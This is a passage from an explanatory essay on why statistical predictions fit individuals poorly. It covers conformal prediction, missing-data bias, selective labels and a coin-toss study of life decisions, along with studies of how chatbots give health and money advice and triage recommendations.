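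The procedure picks out the people on whom the models differ by more than a chosen margin, checks what happened to them, and corrects the model that was further off. It repeats this until few such people remain. Every correction lowers the corrected model's average squared error, so the process has to end.

With a margin of 10 percentage points, models B and C clearly disagree about the 250 nurses who are over 40 and have family in the city. B gives them a 70% chance of finding work and C gives them 35%, while 56% found work. C has the larger error, 21 points, so the procedure raises its forecast for these nurses to 56%. B's forecast is still 14 points too high, and the next round lowers it to 56% too. The two models now agree about our nurse, and both are more accurate than before.

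This is a good answer to the worry that two unimprovable models might disagree widely and leave us no way to choose, but it is less useful to an individual. Here it took 250 people to establish which model was wrong. If the models had disagreed only about the three people who match the nurse exactly, the data could not have settled it. The procedure leads to agreement about almost everyone, and she may be one of the exceptions. The models also agree on 56% only because they were based on family and age. A third model that used her specialism could give her a different probability.

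*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) also concludes that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for a system that makes many predictions but can't solve it for one individual. A fully satisfactory class could not be divided into parts with different rates. There are too many possible divisions to check, so no finite amount of data could confirm that a class meets this standard.

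### Ranges with a guaranteed hit rate

A model can also give a range, such as "between 3 and 25 weeks to find work". Conformal prediction produces ranges that contain the true outcome at least a chosen share of the time.

In the simplest version of the method, an analyst divides the past cases into two parts and uses one to fit any model that predicts how many weeks a nurse will take to find work. The analyst then runs the model on the other part, which might contain 99 nurses, and records how many weeks off each prediction was. For 90% coverage, the analyst sorts the 99 errors and takes the 90th smallest, say 11 weeks. If the model predicts 14 weeks for a new nurse, her range is 14 plus or minus 11, or 3 to 25 weeks.

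The guarantee comes from ranking the errors. If the new nurse is from the same pool as the other 99, her error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It will be among the 90 smallest 90% of the time, and her range will then contain the true outcome. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, although a bad model gives wide ranges. It may fail if the records come from a period when hospitals were hiring and she moves during a hiring freeze, because she is then no longer from the same pool.

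Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, distinguish two promises that a method might make. Let X be the facts about a person, Y the outcome, C(X) the range, and α the share of misses we are willing to accept, here 0.1. The average guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

and the guarantee for each kind of person is

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for almost every x

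The vertical bar means "given that", and x is one particular combination of facts. Both guarantees must hold however the facts are related to the outcomes. Conformal prediction provides the average guarantee, which applies to everyone who might ask as a group.

An average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 nurses know someone at a local hospital and 100 don't. The ranges contain the true outcome for 855 of the 900 (95%) and for 45 of the 100 (45%). Together that is 900 of 1,000, which matches the promised 90%. But if our nurse knows nobody at the hospitals there, her range is more likely to miss the true outcome than contain it.

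### Why the guarantee cannot cover each kind of person

The nurse would want the guarantee that holds for each kind of person. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier result, proved by Vovk (2012) and by Lei and Wasserman (2014), that no useful method can provide it without further assumptions.

When the facts include something finely measured, such as exact income, probably nobody in the records has precisely her combination. Without assumptions, people with exactly that combination might have very different outcomes from people who are nearly the same, and no amount of data can rule this out. The proof shows that if a method promises ranges that contain the true outcome 90% of the time for every combination, those ranges must be infinitely long on average. A range from tomorrow to never, for example, would be correct but useless. The proof does not apply to combinations that many people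 share, such as "nurse in her forties", but a method still needs data on enough people with each combination.

Barber and colleagues then asked for a weaker guarantee of 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. One crude way to get this is to aim for 99% coverage overall. Misses then affect 1% of people, so even if they all fell in one group that made up a tenth of the population, they would affect only 10% of it. But the ranges become much wider. With the 99 nurses, the analyst would have to use the largest error instead of the 90th smallest. Barber and colleagues' main result is that no method can do essentially better than this crude one if the guarantee has to cover every possible group of that size.

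Two ways around the limit remain, and both require someone to add information. One is to name a limited set of groups in advance, such as recent arrivals and long-term residents, and calculate the ranges for each group from its own errors. Each group then gets 90% coverage, provided it has enough people. The three people who match the nurse exactly are too few. With three people, the formula for 90% coverage uses the fourth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so her range would again be infinite. A finite range would need at least nine people. With three, the highest coverage that can be guaranteed is 75%, and the range then depends entirely on the largest of the three errors.

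The other way is to assume that similar people have similar outcomes. Coverage for each kind of person can then approach the target as the data grow. The assumption is often plausible, but the guarantee now depends on it, and someone still has to decide what counts as similar. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists many recent attempts at a guarantee stronger than the average one, along with related proofs that the same difficulty affects estimates of the average or median outcome for a given kind of person.

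### When a group's rate is good evidence

The nurse has to decide anyway, and a percentage from a group she belongs to seems better than nothing. This is a strong reply to all the objections above, and Dawid largely accepts it. He denies that objective individual risks exist, but says the rates among people like Sam can be extremely helpful. The alternative is usually someone's unaided judgement, and Dawid notes that professionals are often very confident in judgements about individuals that prove far from valid.

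Höltgen explains why group rates help. If forecasts are calibrated, adding them up gives the number of events that will happen, but not which ones. An agency that moves 1,000 nurses a year, each with a calibrated forecast of 50%, can budget for about 500 finding work in time without needing to know which 500.

This works only if the forecasts are calibrated on sets of events that the decision-maker values equally. That suits the agency better than the nurse, who will probably resign from a permanent post only once. Höltgen's argument allows forecasts from different methods to be pooled, so she could include calibrated forecasts for the many other decisions in her life. But few of those decisions will have stakes as high as this one, so a bad result here may not average out.

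Group rates are also good evidence only while the nurse knows nothing relevant that sets her apart from the group. If a ward manager in her father's city has already offered her a job, the 70% is still accurate for nurses in general, but it is no longer a sensible estimate for her. She is the person most likely to know such things, so she may have to adjust the figure herself.

The group's past also has to resemble its future. According to Höltgen, if a method's forecasts were 20 percentage points too high on average across a whole population, at most about a tenth of the possible samples of 200 cases would make the error look smaller than 5 points. With samples of 500, the share falls to 0.4%. A long record of good calibration is therefore hard to achieve by luck, as long as the checked cases are a fair sample of those to come and include people like her.

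Dawid suggests that forecasters may do better to use fewer facts than they have. Forecasts based on a few simple characteristics are less personal, but they can be tested against more cases. He thinks this trade-off may be worthwhile in the courts, and that a law could specify which characteristics to use. The person concerned could then appeal if something important had been left out.

Sometimes it does not matter which group is right. In Höltgen's example, getting wet without an umbrella is three times as bad as carrying one on a dry day, so it is better to carry one whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. Forecasts of 40% and 80% therefore lead to the same choice.

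The nurse can do a similar calculation. Suppose staying is worth 0 to her, moving and finding work within six months is worth 2, and moving without finding work is worth −3. If p is her chance of finding work, moving is better on average when 2p − 3(1 − p) is above 0, which means p above 60%. The 70% rate for nurses favours moving, while the rates for people her age and for recent arrivals favour staying. If she has savings that reduce the loss from −3 to −1, the threshold falls to 33%. All three rates are now above it, although the rate for recent arrivals, 35%, is only just above. She then no longer needs to decide which group she belongs to, and can check how long her savings would last.

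## What do records leave out, and does more data help?

The nurse could set probabilities aside and ask how many people who gave up a job to live near a frail parent are glad they did. An agency could answer from a survey, and a chatbot from what such people have written. Both sources will leave out some of these people, and whether more data would help depends on why they are missing.

### Three kinds of missing data

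In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the reasons data are missing. Statisticians now distinguish three cases. In a survey of movers, let Y be whether a mover is glad, X the facts the agency holds about every mover, and R whether the mover answers.

| Kind | Condition | In the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | P(R \| X, Y) = P(R) | The post office loses some of the forms, whoever sent them |
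| Missing at random | P(R \| X, Y) = P(R \| X) | Movers with jobs answer more often, but among people with the same job status the glad and the sorry answer equally often |
| Missing not at random | R depends on Y even among people with the same X | People who regret the move throw the form away |

Data are "missing at random" when the known facts fully account for the pattern of gaps. The name is confusing because it suggests there is no pattern.

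Forms lost in the post only make the sample smaller. If whether people answer depends only on whether they found work, the agency can correct for it. Suppose 500 of 1,000 movers found work and 450 of them are glad, while only 150 of the 500 without work are glad. The true share is 60%. If half of the movers with work answer and a fifth of those without, the agency gets 250 answers from people with work (225 glad) and 100 from people without (30 glad), so 73% of the answers are glad. But if tax records show that half of all movers found work, the agency can average the two groups' rates, 90% and 30%, to get the true 60%.

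This correction fails when people who regret the move throw the form away. The agency would have to know how many did so, and it cannot learn that from the answers it has received. For the same reason, it cannot use those answers to check whether its data are missing at random, so it has to assume something about the people who never replied.

### Why a bigger survey gives the same wrong answer

Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 movers are glad, and that half of the glad movers answer the survey but only a fifth of the others do. The agency receives 300 glad answers and 80 others, so 79% of the answers are glad. It might then decide that 1,000 movers were too few and survey 100,000.

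| | 1,000 movers | 100,000 movers |
|---|---|---|
| Glad, and answered | 300 | 30,000 |
| Not glad, and answered | 80 | 8,000 |
| Share of answers that are glad | 79% | 79% |
| Usual margin of error | ±4 points | ±0.4 points |
| True share, if the silent could all be glad or all be sorry | 30% to 92% | 30% to 92% |

The larger survey gives the same wrong figure with a tenth of the margin of error, so it looks much more trustworthy. But the margin of error covers only chance in who was sampled, not the error from people who were sampled and didn't reply. If seven randomly chosen movers all replied, the result would typically miss the true 60% by about as much as the result from the 38,000 answers does.

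A small random sample of the people who did not answer would help a great deal. In the smaller survey there were 620 of them. The agency could pick 62 at random and keep phoning until each one replied. About 30 would turn out to be glad, which suggests that about 300 of the 620 are glad. Adding the 300 glad answers the agency already has gives 600 out of 1,000. The estimate would have a margin of about 8 percentage points, but it would be centred on the true figure. In practice some of the 62 would never pick up the phone, so the same problem would remain on a smaller scale.

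### Models tested on new patients

People can also be absent because no study recruited them, and a model's predictions for them then assume they are like the people in its training data. Researchers have examined this problem closely in schizophrenia, where antipsychotic drugs help some patients much more than others and psychiatrists have no established way to predict who will benefit.

In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud and colleagues used several independent trials of antipsychotics to test whether models could predict patients' outcomes. The models were accurate for patients in the trial they were built on, but did no better than chance for patients in other trials. Training on several trials together and predicting the one left out did not help. The researchers suspected that the trials were too different from one another.

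Later work offers another explanation, that the models had too many predictors (facts about each patient) for the number of patients. They had 137 or 217 predictors and at most about 1,400 patients to learn from. In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) used data from the same provider to test whether the number of predictors alone could account for the failure. They mixed patients from 18 trials and split them at random, so that differences between trials could not cause a failure. They then trained models on 33 predictors (30 symptom ratings, age, sex, and whether the patient took the drug or a placebo) and compared them with the same models trained with 104 or 184 columns of random numbers added, which brought the totals to 137 and 217.

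They measured balanced accuracy, which averages how often the model was right about patients who improved and how often it was right about patients who did not. Guessing scores 0.50. With the random columns, one kind of model fell from 0.61 to 0.53 and another from 0.58 to 0.54. Both then did about as badly as Chekroud and colleagues' models had done on new trials.

The random columns did harm because extra columns can raise learning error when there are few patients, as Lundberg and colleagues warned. This contradicts a widely shared view, described in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, that developers should give an algorithm all the data they have because it will use whatever is informative and harmlessly discard the rest.

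Training on more patients slightly improved predictions of who would recover. When Hieronymus and colleagues raised the number of training cases from 384 to 4,384, balanced accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.63. On three further trials not used in training, it rose from 0.63 to 0.68. In simulations with strong predictors, a model found them even in small samples. The researchers infer that the facts trials usually collect probably include no strong, simple predictor of recovery.

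A balanced accuracy of 0.63 is of limited use to a patient. About 35 in 100 of these patients were in remission after four weeks, meaning that their main symptoms were mild at most. If the model correctly classifies 63% of them and 63% of the others, it will predict remission for about 46 of the 100, and 22 of those 46 will be in remission. A patient's chance of remission would then be 48% if the model predicted it and 24% if it did not, compared with 35% without a prediction.

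In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test of whether models trained on one group of patients work on another. One group had 594 patients with long-standing schizophrenia, aged 41 on average, and the other had 323 patients in a first episode of psychosis, aged 26 on average. After three months, 31% of the older group and 68% of the younger group were in remission. Models trained on either group predicted remission in the other with a balanced accuracy of 64% to 66%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

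The probabilities were less reliable than the classifications. They differed from the observed rates by 16 to 18 percentage points on average, where 10 or less usually counts as good. Accuracy also varied with sex, ethnicity and medication. The researchers could not compare ethnic groups among the first-episode patients, because about 96% of those patients were white. In the other sample, they had to group everyone who was not white together. When a sample includes too few people from a group, it is also hard to check how well a model works for them.

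Together, these studies weaken the claim that clinical models cannot work outside their own trials. Models with fewer, better-chosen predictors do work in other trials, with modest accuracy. But all the patients had agreed to join a trial and stayed long enough to have an outcome recorded. In the 18 trials, 39% of patients on placebo and 28% on the drugs had left by week four. If patients tended to leave because they were getting worse, their outcomes are missing not at random.

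### Whose experience is in the text

A chatbot's training text is like a survey in which people decide for themselves whether to take part, and nobody knows the response rate. Companies behind the leading chatbots publish little about their training text, so much of what outsiders know concerns older models. For GPT-2, a 2019 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI gathered web pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to and rated well. Pew Research Center surveys a few years earlier had found that Reddit's American users were mostly men and mostly under 30. Those surveys describe the people who chose the links, who may differ from the people who wrote the pages, and today's models learn from much wider collections. Still, people who give up work to look after a parent are more often middle-aged women, so links chosen by a mostly young, mostly male group are an odd way to select accounts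 of their experience.

It is hard to say which way the text is skewed. Someone may post on a carers' forum in the worst week of the year and never return to report that things improved. Someone else may write a memoir because the story ended well. A person caring for a parent at all hours may write nothing. If people who are glad of their decision write more often than people who regret it, the calculation above applies, and collecting a hundred times as much text will not change the balance.

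Developers have fewer remedies than the agency. The agency knows how many forms it sent, so it can phone a sample of the people who did not reply. A developer does not know who moved and wrote nothing, and often cannot tell the age or sex of those who did write. Further training on people's ratings of answers changes which answers the chatbot tends to give, but adds no information about the movers who never wrote. The best remedy is probably to have the chatbot consult a proper survey of carers when there is one, and tell users when there is not.

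### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even if every mover answered the survey, the data still wouldn't include how happy they would have been if they had stayed. For each person, let Y(1) be their happiness if they move and Y(0) their happiness if they stay. The effect of moving is Y(1) − Y(0).

Comparing movers with stayers seems an obvious substitute. The difference between their averages has two parts:

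average of Y(1) for movers − average of Y(0) for stayers
= effect of moving on the movers + (average of Y(0) for movers − average of Y(0) for stayers)

The bracketed term is how much the two groups would have differed if nobody had moved. Suppose movers rate their happiness at 7 out of 10 and stayers at 6. If the people who moved were closer to their parents and had more money, they might have scored 7 at home too. Moving would then have had no effect, but comparing a million movers with a million stayers would still show a difference of 1. Adjusting for money helps if the records include it, but they rarely include how close people are to their parents.

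Institutions face a version of this problem in which they see no outcomes for one of their choices. Lakkaraju and colleagues named it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid, and a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant on bail. The outcome, or label, is missing because of an earlier human decision, and the person who made it may have had good reasons.

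Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge detains 60 of them because of something she noticed in the courtroom, such as a threat to a witness, and releases the other 40, of whom 4 commit a crime. A model trained on the released defendants will estimate a 10% risk for everyone with that file. If half of the 60 would also have committed a crime, a court that released all 100 on the model's advice would see 34 of them commit crimes instead of the expected 10. Data on another thousand defendants with the same file and the same judge would not correct the estimate, because the model would still learn only from the defendants she released.

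Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a remedy called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, so they all see similar defendants. The most lenient judge releases 900 of her 1,000 defendants, and 180 fail to return. A stricter judge releases 700 of 1,000, and 105 fail to return. An analyst takes the lenient judge's 900 and has the model detain the 200 it rates riskiest. If 90 of those 200 had failed to return, 90 failures remain among the model's 700 releases, fewer than the stricter judge's 105. The comparison is fair because the lenient judge released all 900, so every outcome is on record. Contraction cannot assess a model that would release more people than she did, and it gives no information about the 100 she detained.

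Another approach is to fill some of the gaps with experts' decisions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes that a model can learn from these decisions where experts agree on a kind of case and there is reason to think their agreement comes from expertise. The second condition is hard to meet, because experts who share a prejudice will also agree with one another.

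*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied this kind of reasoning to bail on a large scale, using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to deal with the missing outcomes. In one simulation, releasing people according to the model's ranking cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. The model could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. These large effects suggest that selective labels need not stop a model from improving on human decisions. However, they were simulated rather than observed in court, and the "up to" figures are the most favourable ones.

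The problem is still unsolved. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes newer statistical methods for it and notes that it is hard because the data for judging a new system come from the system it is meant to replace.

### A coin toss for people who could not decide

A randomised trial gets round the missing outcomes by making two groups alike before they choose. Nobody can order people at random to quit their jobs or leave their partners, but the economist Steven Levitt found a way to approximate such a trial, described in *Heads or Tails* (2020). In January 2013 he opened a website where people struggling with a decision picked a question from a list, answered a short survey, and watched a virtual coin land on "change" or "no change". They made 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about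 ending a relationship. Levitt surveyed the participants again after two and six months, and about 30% of them also named a friend or relative he could ask.

Many people followed the coin toss. Across all the questions, those whose toss favored a change were about 25 percentage points more likely to have made one after two months. For the decisions that independent raters judged important, the gap was 11 points.

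People who made an important change were about 1 point happier at six months than those who did not, on a scale where the average was about 7. (The article describes the scale in one place as having seven points and in another as having ten, and only ten fits that average.) This comparison has the flaw described above, since people who quit their jobs differ from people who stay. The coin removes the flaw, because chance alone decided who got which result. Levitt therefore compared everyone told to change with everyone told not to, whatever they then did, and divided:

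effect of changing = difference in average happiness between the two groups ÷ difference in the share who changed

For important decisions, the estimate at six months was 2.15 points. The coin changed what only about 11 in 100 people did, so the two groups differed by about a quarter of a point, and dividing that difference by 0.11 made it about nine times larger. The standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) was 0.65, so anything from about 0.9 to 3.4 points is plausible. At two months the estimate was 0.55, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

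Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about big changes. If people were evenly torn between two options and judged them well, the coin should have made no difference on average. He calls the results only suggestive, and there are several reasons to agree with him.

The participants were volunteers, mostly young, male and highly educated, and many were fans of *Freakonomics*, the series of books and podcasts that Levitt co-created. Levitt recruited them partly through Reddit, so his sample and GPT-2's training data share some bias. He sought out people who could not make up their minds, and the estimate covers only those so undecided that a coin could sway them. It provides little evidence about someone who is fairly sure, or about whether quitting would be good for a person who has never considered it.

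Estimates for single decisions are very rough. The estimated gain from quitting a job was 5.2 points, which is implausibly large on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of 2.3. For "Should I move?", the question closest to the nurse's, 762 people tossed the coin, but after two months the result had made almost no difference to whether they had moved. The estimate is calculated by dividing by that difference, so it came to 56 points. At six months it was 3.2, with a standard error of 2.8, which is compatible with a large gain or a moderate loss.

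The method also assumes that the coin affects happiness only through the choice. Someone who stays with a partner after the coin came up for leaving might feel worse for having ignored it, and the method would count that as evidence for leaving.

Not everyone answered the later surveys, but the friends' reports help show who did. Among people whose friend said they had made an important change, 82% of the happier ones answered at six months, compared with 69% of the less happy ones. As a rough guide, those rates would turn the true 60% in the survey of movers into 64%, which is much closer than 79%. But people who named a friend answered more often than others, so an ordinary survey would probably do worse. Levitt estimates that the simple comparison at six months was exaggerated by about 20% because happy changers were more likely to reply. This should have had little effect on the comparison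 by coin toss, because both groups included happy changers.

### Does a good prediction show what to do?

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan examined eight consequential uses of prediction and found that their criticisms applied to all eight. One criticism is that an accurate forecast of an outcome does not show which decision would improve it, which is why the nurse needs a forecast for staying as well as one for going.

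Suppose a council wants to prevent family carers from becoming too exhausted to continue, and can pay for a weekly helper for 100 of them. A perfectly calibrated model sorts 200 carers into two groups.

| | Risk without a helper | Risk with a helper | Breakdowns that 100 helpers prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 carers at high risk | 80% | 75% | 5 |
| 100 carers at moderate risk | 40% | 15% | 25 |

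The model predicts only the column without a helper. A council that follows it will send the helpers to the high-risk carers and prevent 5 breakdowns when it could have prevented 25. A more accurate model of the same outcome would lead to the same choice. The high-risk carers may need something else, such as a nursing home place for the parent, and the risk score cannot show that either.

Defenders of prediction can reply that some decisions need only one forecast. A judge knows that a detained defendant will not miss the trial, so the only open question is what would happen on release, which Kleinberg and colleagues' model addressed. That is a fair defence of their study, but it treats jail and release as the only options, and a court could also send reminders or pay for the defendant's travel. It also leaves out the later effects of detention on the defendant's job and family. Kleinberg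 and colleagues themselves conclude that the gains depend on being clear about how predictions relate to decisions, so the two sides are closer than the title *Against Predictive Optimization* suggests.

Another reply is that a risk ranking finds the right carers if the council believes that people in the worst position should come first, even when help achieves less for them. Putting them first is a reasonable view of fairness, but the council should then state this aim and stop justifying the model by the number of breakdowns it prevents.

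People who decide without a model also make predictions, often poor ones. Wang and colleagues respond that developers should have to show that a tool does no harm. Whether a tool does harm depends largely on what it would replace, and for bail, at least, the simulation suggests that existing decisions could be much better.

The most constructive reply is to change what the model predicts. The council could allocate helpers by lottery for a year, compare carers who did and did not get one, and train a model on the difference. That would show roughly which kinds of carer gain most. It would take many more people than predicting breakdowns does, because the difference in gains between two kinds of carer is usually small compared with the ordinary variation in how carers fare. It also requires a benefit that the council can allocate by lottery. The council cannot allocate the nurse's move, so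 a chatbot advising her has no such trial to draw on.

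## What goes wrong when a chatbot lacks facts about the person?

Most of the gaps described so far concern other people, such as movers who never answered a survey or patients whom no trial recruited. A chatbot also lacks facts about the person it is advising. That gap looks easier to close, because the person can supply the facts. The nurse knows her savings, her debts and whether her back is strong enough for lifting her father, but the chatbot will still answer if she leaves these out.

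### One answer for everyone who asks

In an invented case, 100 nurses each type only "Should I leave my job to look after my father?" to a chatbot. Eighty have savings and 20 do not. The chatbot could suggest a year of unpaid leave, which is worth 3 to a nurse with savings and −6 to a nurse without, because she would fall behind on her rent. Or it could suggest keeping the job and paying for some help, which is worth 1 to every nurse.

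| Advice | 80 nurses with savings | 20 nurses without | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave for everyone | 3 | −6 | 1.2 |
| Keep the job, for everyone | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Leave only for those with savings | 3 | 1 | 2.6 |

A chatbot that doesn't know who has savings does best on average by suggesting leave to everyone, which harms 20 of the 100 even if everything it says is true. Real chatbots don't do this calculation, but training on people's ratings will tend to make them favour an answer that suits most of those who ask. Without facts about the user, the answer fits an implied average user, and it fits worse the further someone's circumstances are from the average.

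The chatbot could also cover both cases by recommending leave to anyone whose savings would pay a year's rent and the job to everyone else. The nurse would then have to work out which recommendation applies to her. She can do that easily by checking her savings, but someone asking about chest pain can find it hard to tell which advice fits their case.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much the safety of a general answer depends on who receives it. They wrote 48 questions about health and money, modelled on Reddit posts, including one on how to decide whether to move a parent into assisted living. They put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of invented clients, each with 14 facts such as income, debt, family situation and health. Highly vulnerable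 clients had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to help.

Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the same answers twice on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once with no information about the user and once with a profile.

| User's vulnerability | Rating without the profile | Rating with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 |
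| Medium, money questions | 5 | about 5 |
| Medium, health questions | 5 | 4 |
| High | 5 | 3 |

On this scale, 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. Kempermann and colleagues conclude that a judge who knows nothing about the user also assumes an average user, so a safety test that leaves out facts about the user will miss the people most at risk.

The size of the two-point drop is uncertain. Kempermann and colleagues did not compare the judge's ratings with those of human experts. They take some reassurance from finding the same pattern for three models and two subjects, but the same judge rated everything, so a bias in the judge would have appeared everywhere too. The judge's instructions also allowed it to rate an answer one point lower for a highly vulnerable user and one point higher for a user with low vulnerability, which could account for up to half of the drop. A drop is still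 easy to believe, since advice to invest or change a diet is riskier for someone with no money or poor health.

### Would a fuller question help?

In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question. They chose the facts using two rankings. For each topic, ten professionals ranked the 14 facts by how much each matters for safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one.

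With the added facts, ratings for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the ratings the judge gave without a profile. Ratings for users with medium vulnerability barely moved.

Who ranked the facts made no significant difference, because the two rankings were so alike. On average, their top fives shared 4.5 facts for health topics and 3.75 for money, while two lists of five drawn at random from 14 would share fewer than two on average. So people seem to have a fair idea of what kinds of facts matter, at least when a researcher shows them a list. Kempermann and colleagues did not observe real questions, and people may not think of those facts when they type a question on their own.

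The gap may have remained for several reasons. The models still lacked nine of the 14 facts, and the judge could still take off its extra point. Part of the gap may also have little to do with information, because a person with debts, no savings and poor health runs more risk from almost any decision, however well her adviser knows her. More data could fix only the missing facts. The experiment cannot show how much those facts matter, since it never gave the models more than five of the 14. They probably matter somewhat, because financial advice improved when the prompt included more details in the research on job loss that MIT Sloan summarised.

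Some chatbots now store facts from earlier conversations, which might supply more of the profile without effort from the user, but Kempermann and colleagues did not test this.

### What gets lost between a patient and a chatbot

Kempermann and colleagues used a program to write the questions in their experiments, but real people choose what to type and then have to decide what to do with the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied both steps in a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

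Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Participants played the patient, chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups had to consult a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

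When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively.

The control group did better at naming relevant conditions. Their odds of naming one (the share who did, divided by the share who did not) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which means that at most 48% of the control group named one. The groups did not differ significantly in deciding what to do, and overall only 43% of those answers were right.

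| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model had the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentioned one during the chat | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The person named one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The middle row splits the drop into two parts. The rate fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the chat, and by at least 34 more after a relevant condition had appeared on the person's screen. Missing facts can explain only the first, smaller part.

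The researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned further symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. In the other nine, the model had only that partial information. Someone who types that their head really hurts may not mention that the pain came on suddenly, which suggests a bleed around the brain. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients often do not know which symptoms matter.

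Omissions did not cause all of the first loss. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. Twice, a model focused on a single term in the message that had little to do with the problem, in one case "Saudi Arabia". Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. One participant withheld information on purpose, to check the chatbot's suggestions against it.

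The second loss came when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions people listed at the end, 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than if they had chosen at random. This is a problem for answers that list several possibilities and leave the reader to choose.

The participants were reading from a script, so they might have skimmed it or left out details that a person in real pain would mention. But a real patient might also be too frightened to write a clear message. The control group had the same script, so the comparison between the groups is fair, but the losses could be larger or smaller in real life.

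Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A developer who tests a chatbot only on simulated users could easily miss the problem.

### When extra facts help and when they mislead

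Test results can give a chatbot much better information than a description of symptoms. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, examined what such results add. They tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool, within days of its launch by OpenAI on 7 January 2026.

The researchers wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory values, vital signs or a physical examination. They ran each version 16 times, for a total of 960 responses, varying the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had offered an opinion. The tool chose one of four levels of care, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. Three doctors had already decided which levels were correct, and in half of the 60 versions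 they accepted only one.

| Clear-cut cases | Symptoms only | With test results and measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Correct level, all cases | 54.6% | 77.9% |
| Mild cases sent to a doctor needlessly | 95.3% | 34.4% |
| Emergencies advised to wait 24 to 48 hours | 46.9% | 56.2% |

The extra findings in the first row produced 56 more correct responses, 39 of them for patients with mild illnesses who could have stayed at home. A negative test for strep bacteria, for example, removes the main reason to see a doctor about a sore throat.

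The result for emergencies went the other way, although a difference this small could be chance. The figures came from only two scenarios, and the findings affected them differently. One was diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which diabetes causes acid to build up in the blood. With symptoms alone, all 16 responses advised going to the emergency department. When laboratory values were added, 5 of 16 advised waiting a day or two. The values were only mildly abnormal, and one response described the patient's potassium and creatinine as reassuring.

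In the other scenario, a severe asthma attack, 15 of 16 responses were not urgent enough without the findings, and 13 of 16 were not urgent enough with them. In one explanation, the chatbot identified the raised carbon dioxide in the patient's blood as an early sign that he wasn't ventilating well, then discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences.

Both patients needed urgent care because they could get worse quickly. A single set of readings describes one moment, so mild readings make the illness look mild. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested the tool on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and none of the 128 responses underestimated them. They suggest that the tool recognises classic cases but fails when urgency depends on how an illness develops. For the asthma patient, it might have been more useful to know how his readings had changed over the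 past few hours.

Even an irrelevant fact can make a chatbot's response worse. In one case, a 27-year-old reported suicidal thoughts and had a method in mind. A crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case included no test results, but in none when it included normal blood results, which have no bearing on suicide risk. Ramaswamy and colleagues then wrote five more cases of suicidal thoughts. Across all seven cases, each in two versions, the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 versions. It appeared more reliably for the patient who had no method in mind than for those who did.

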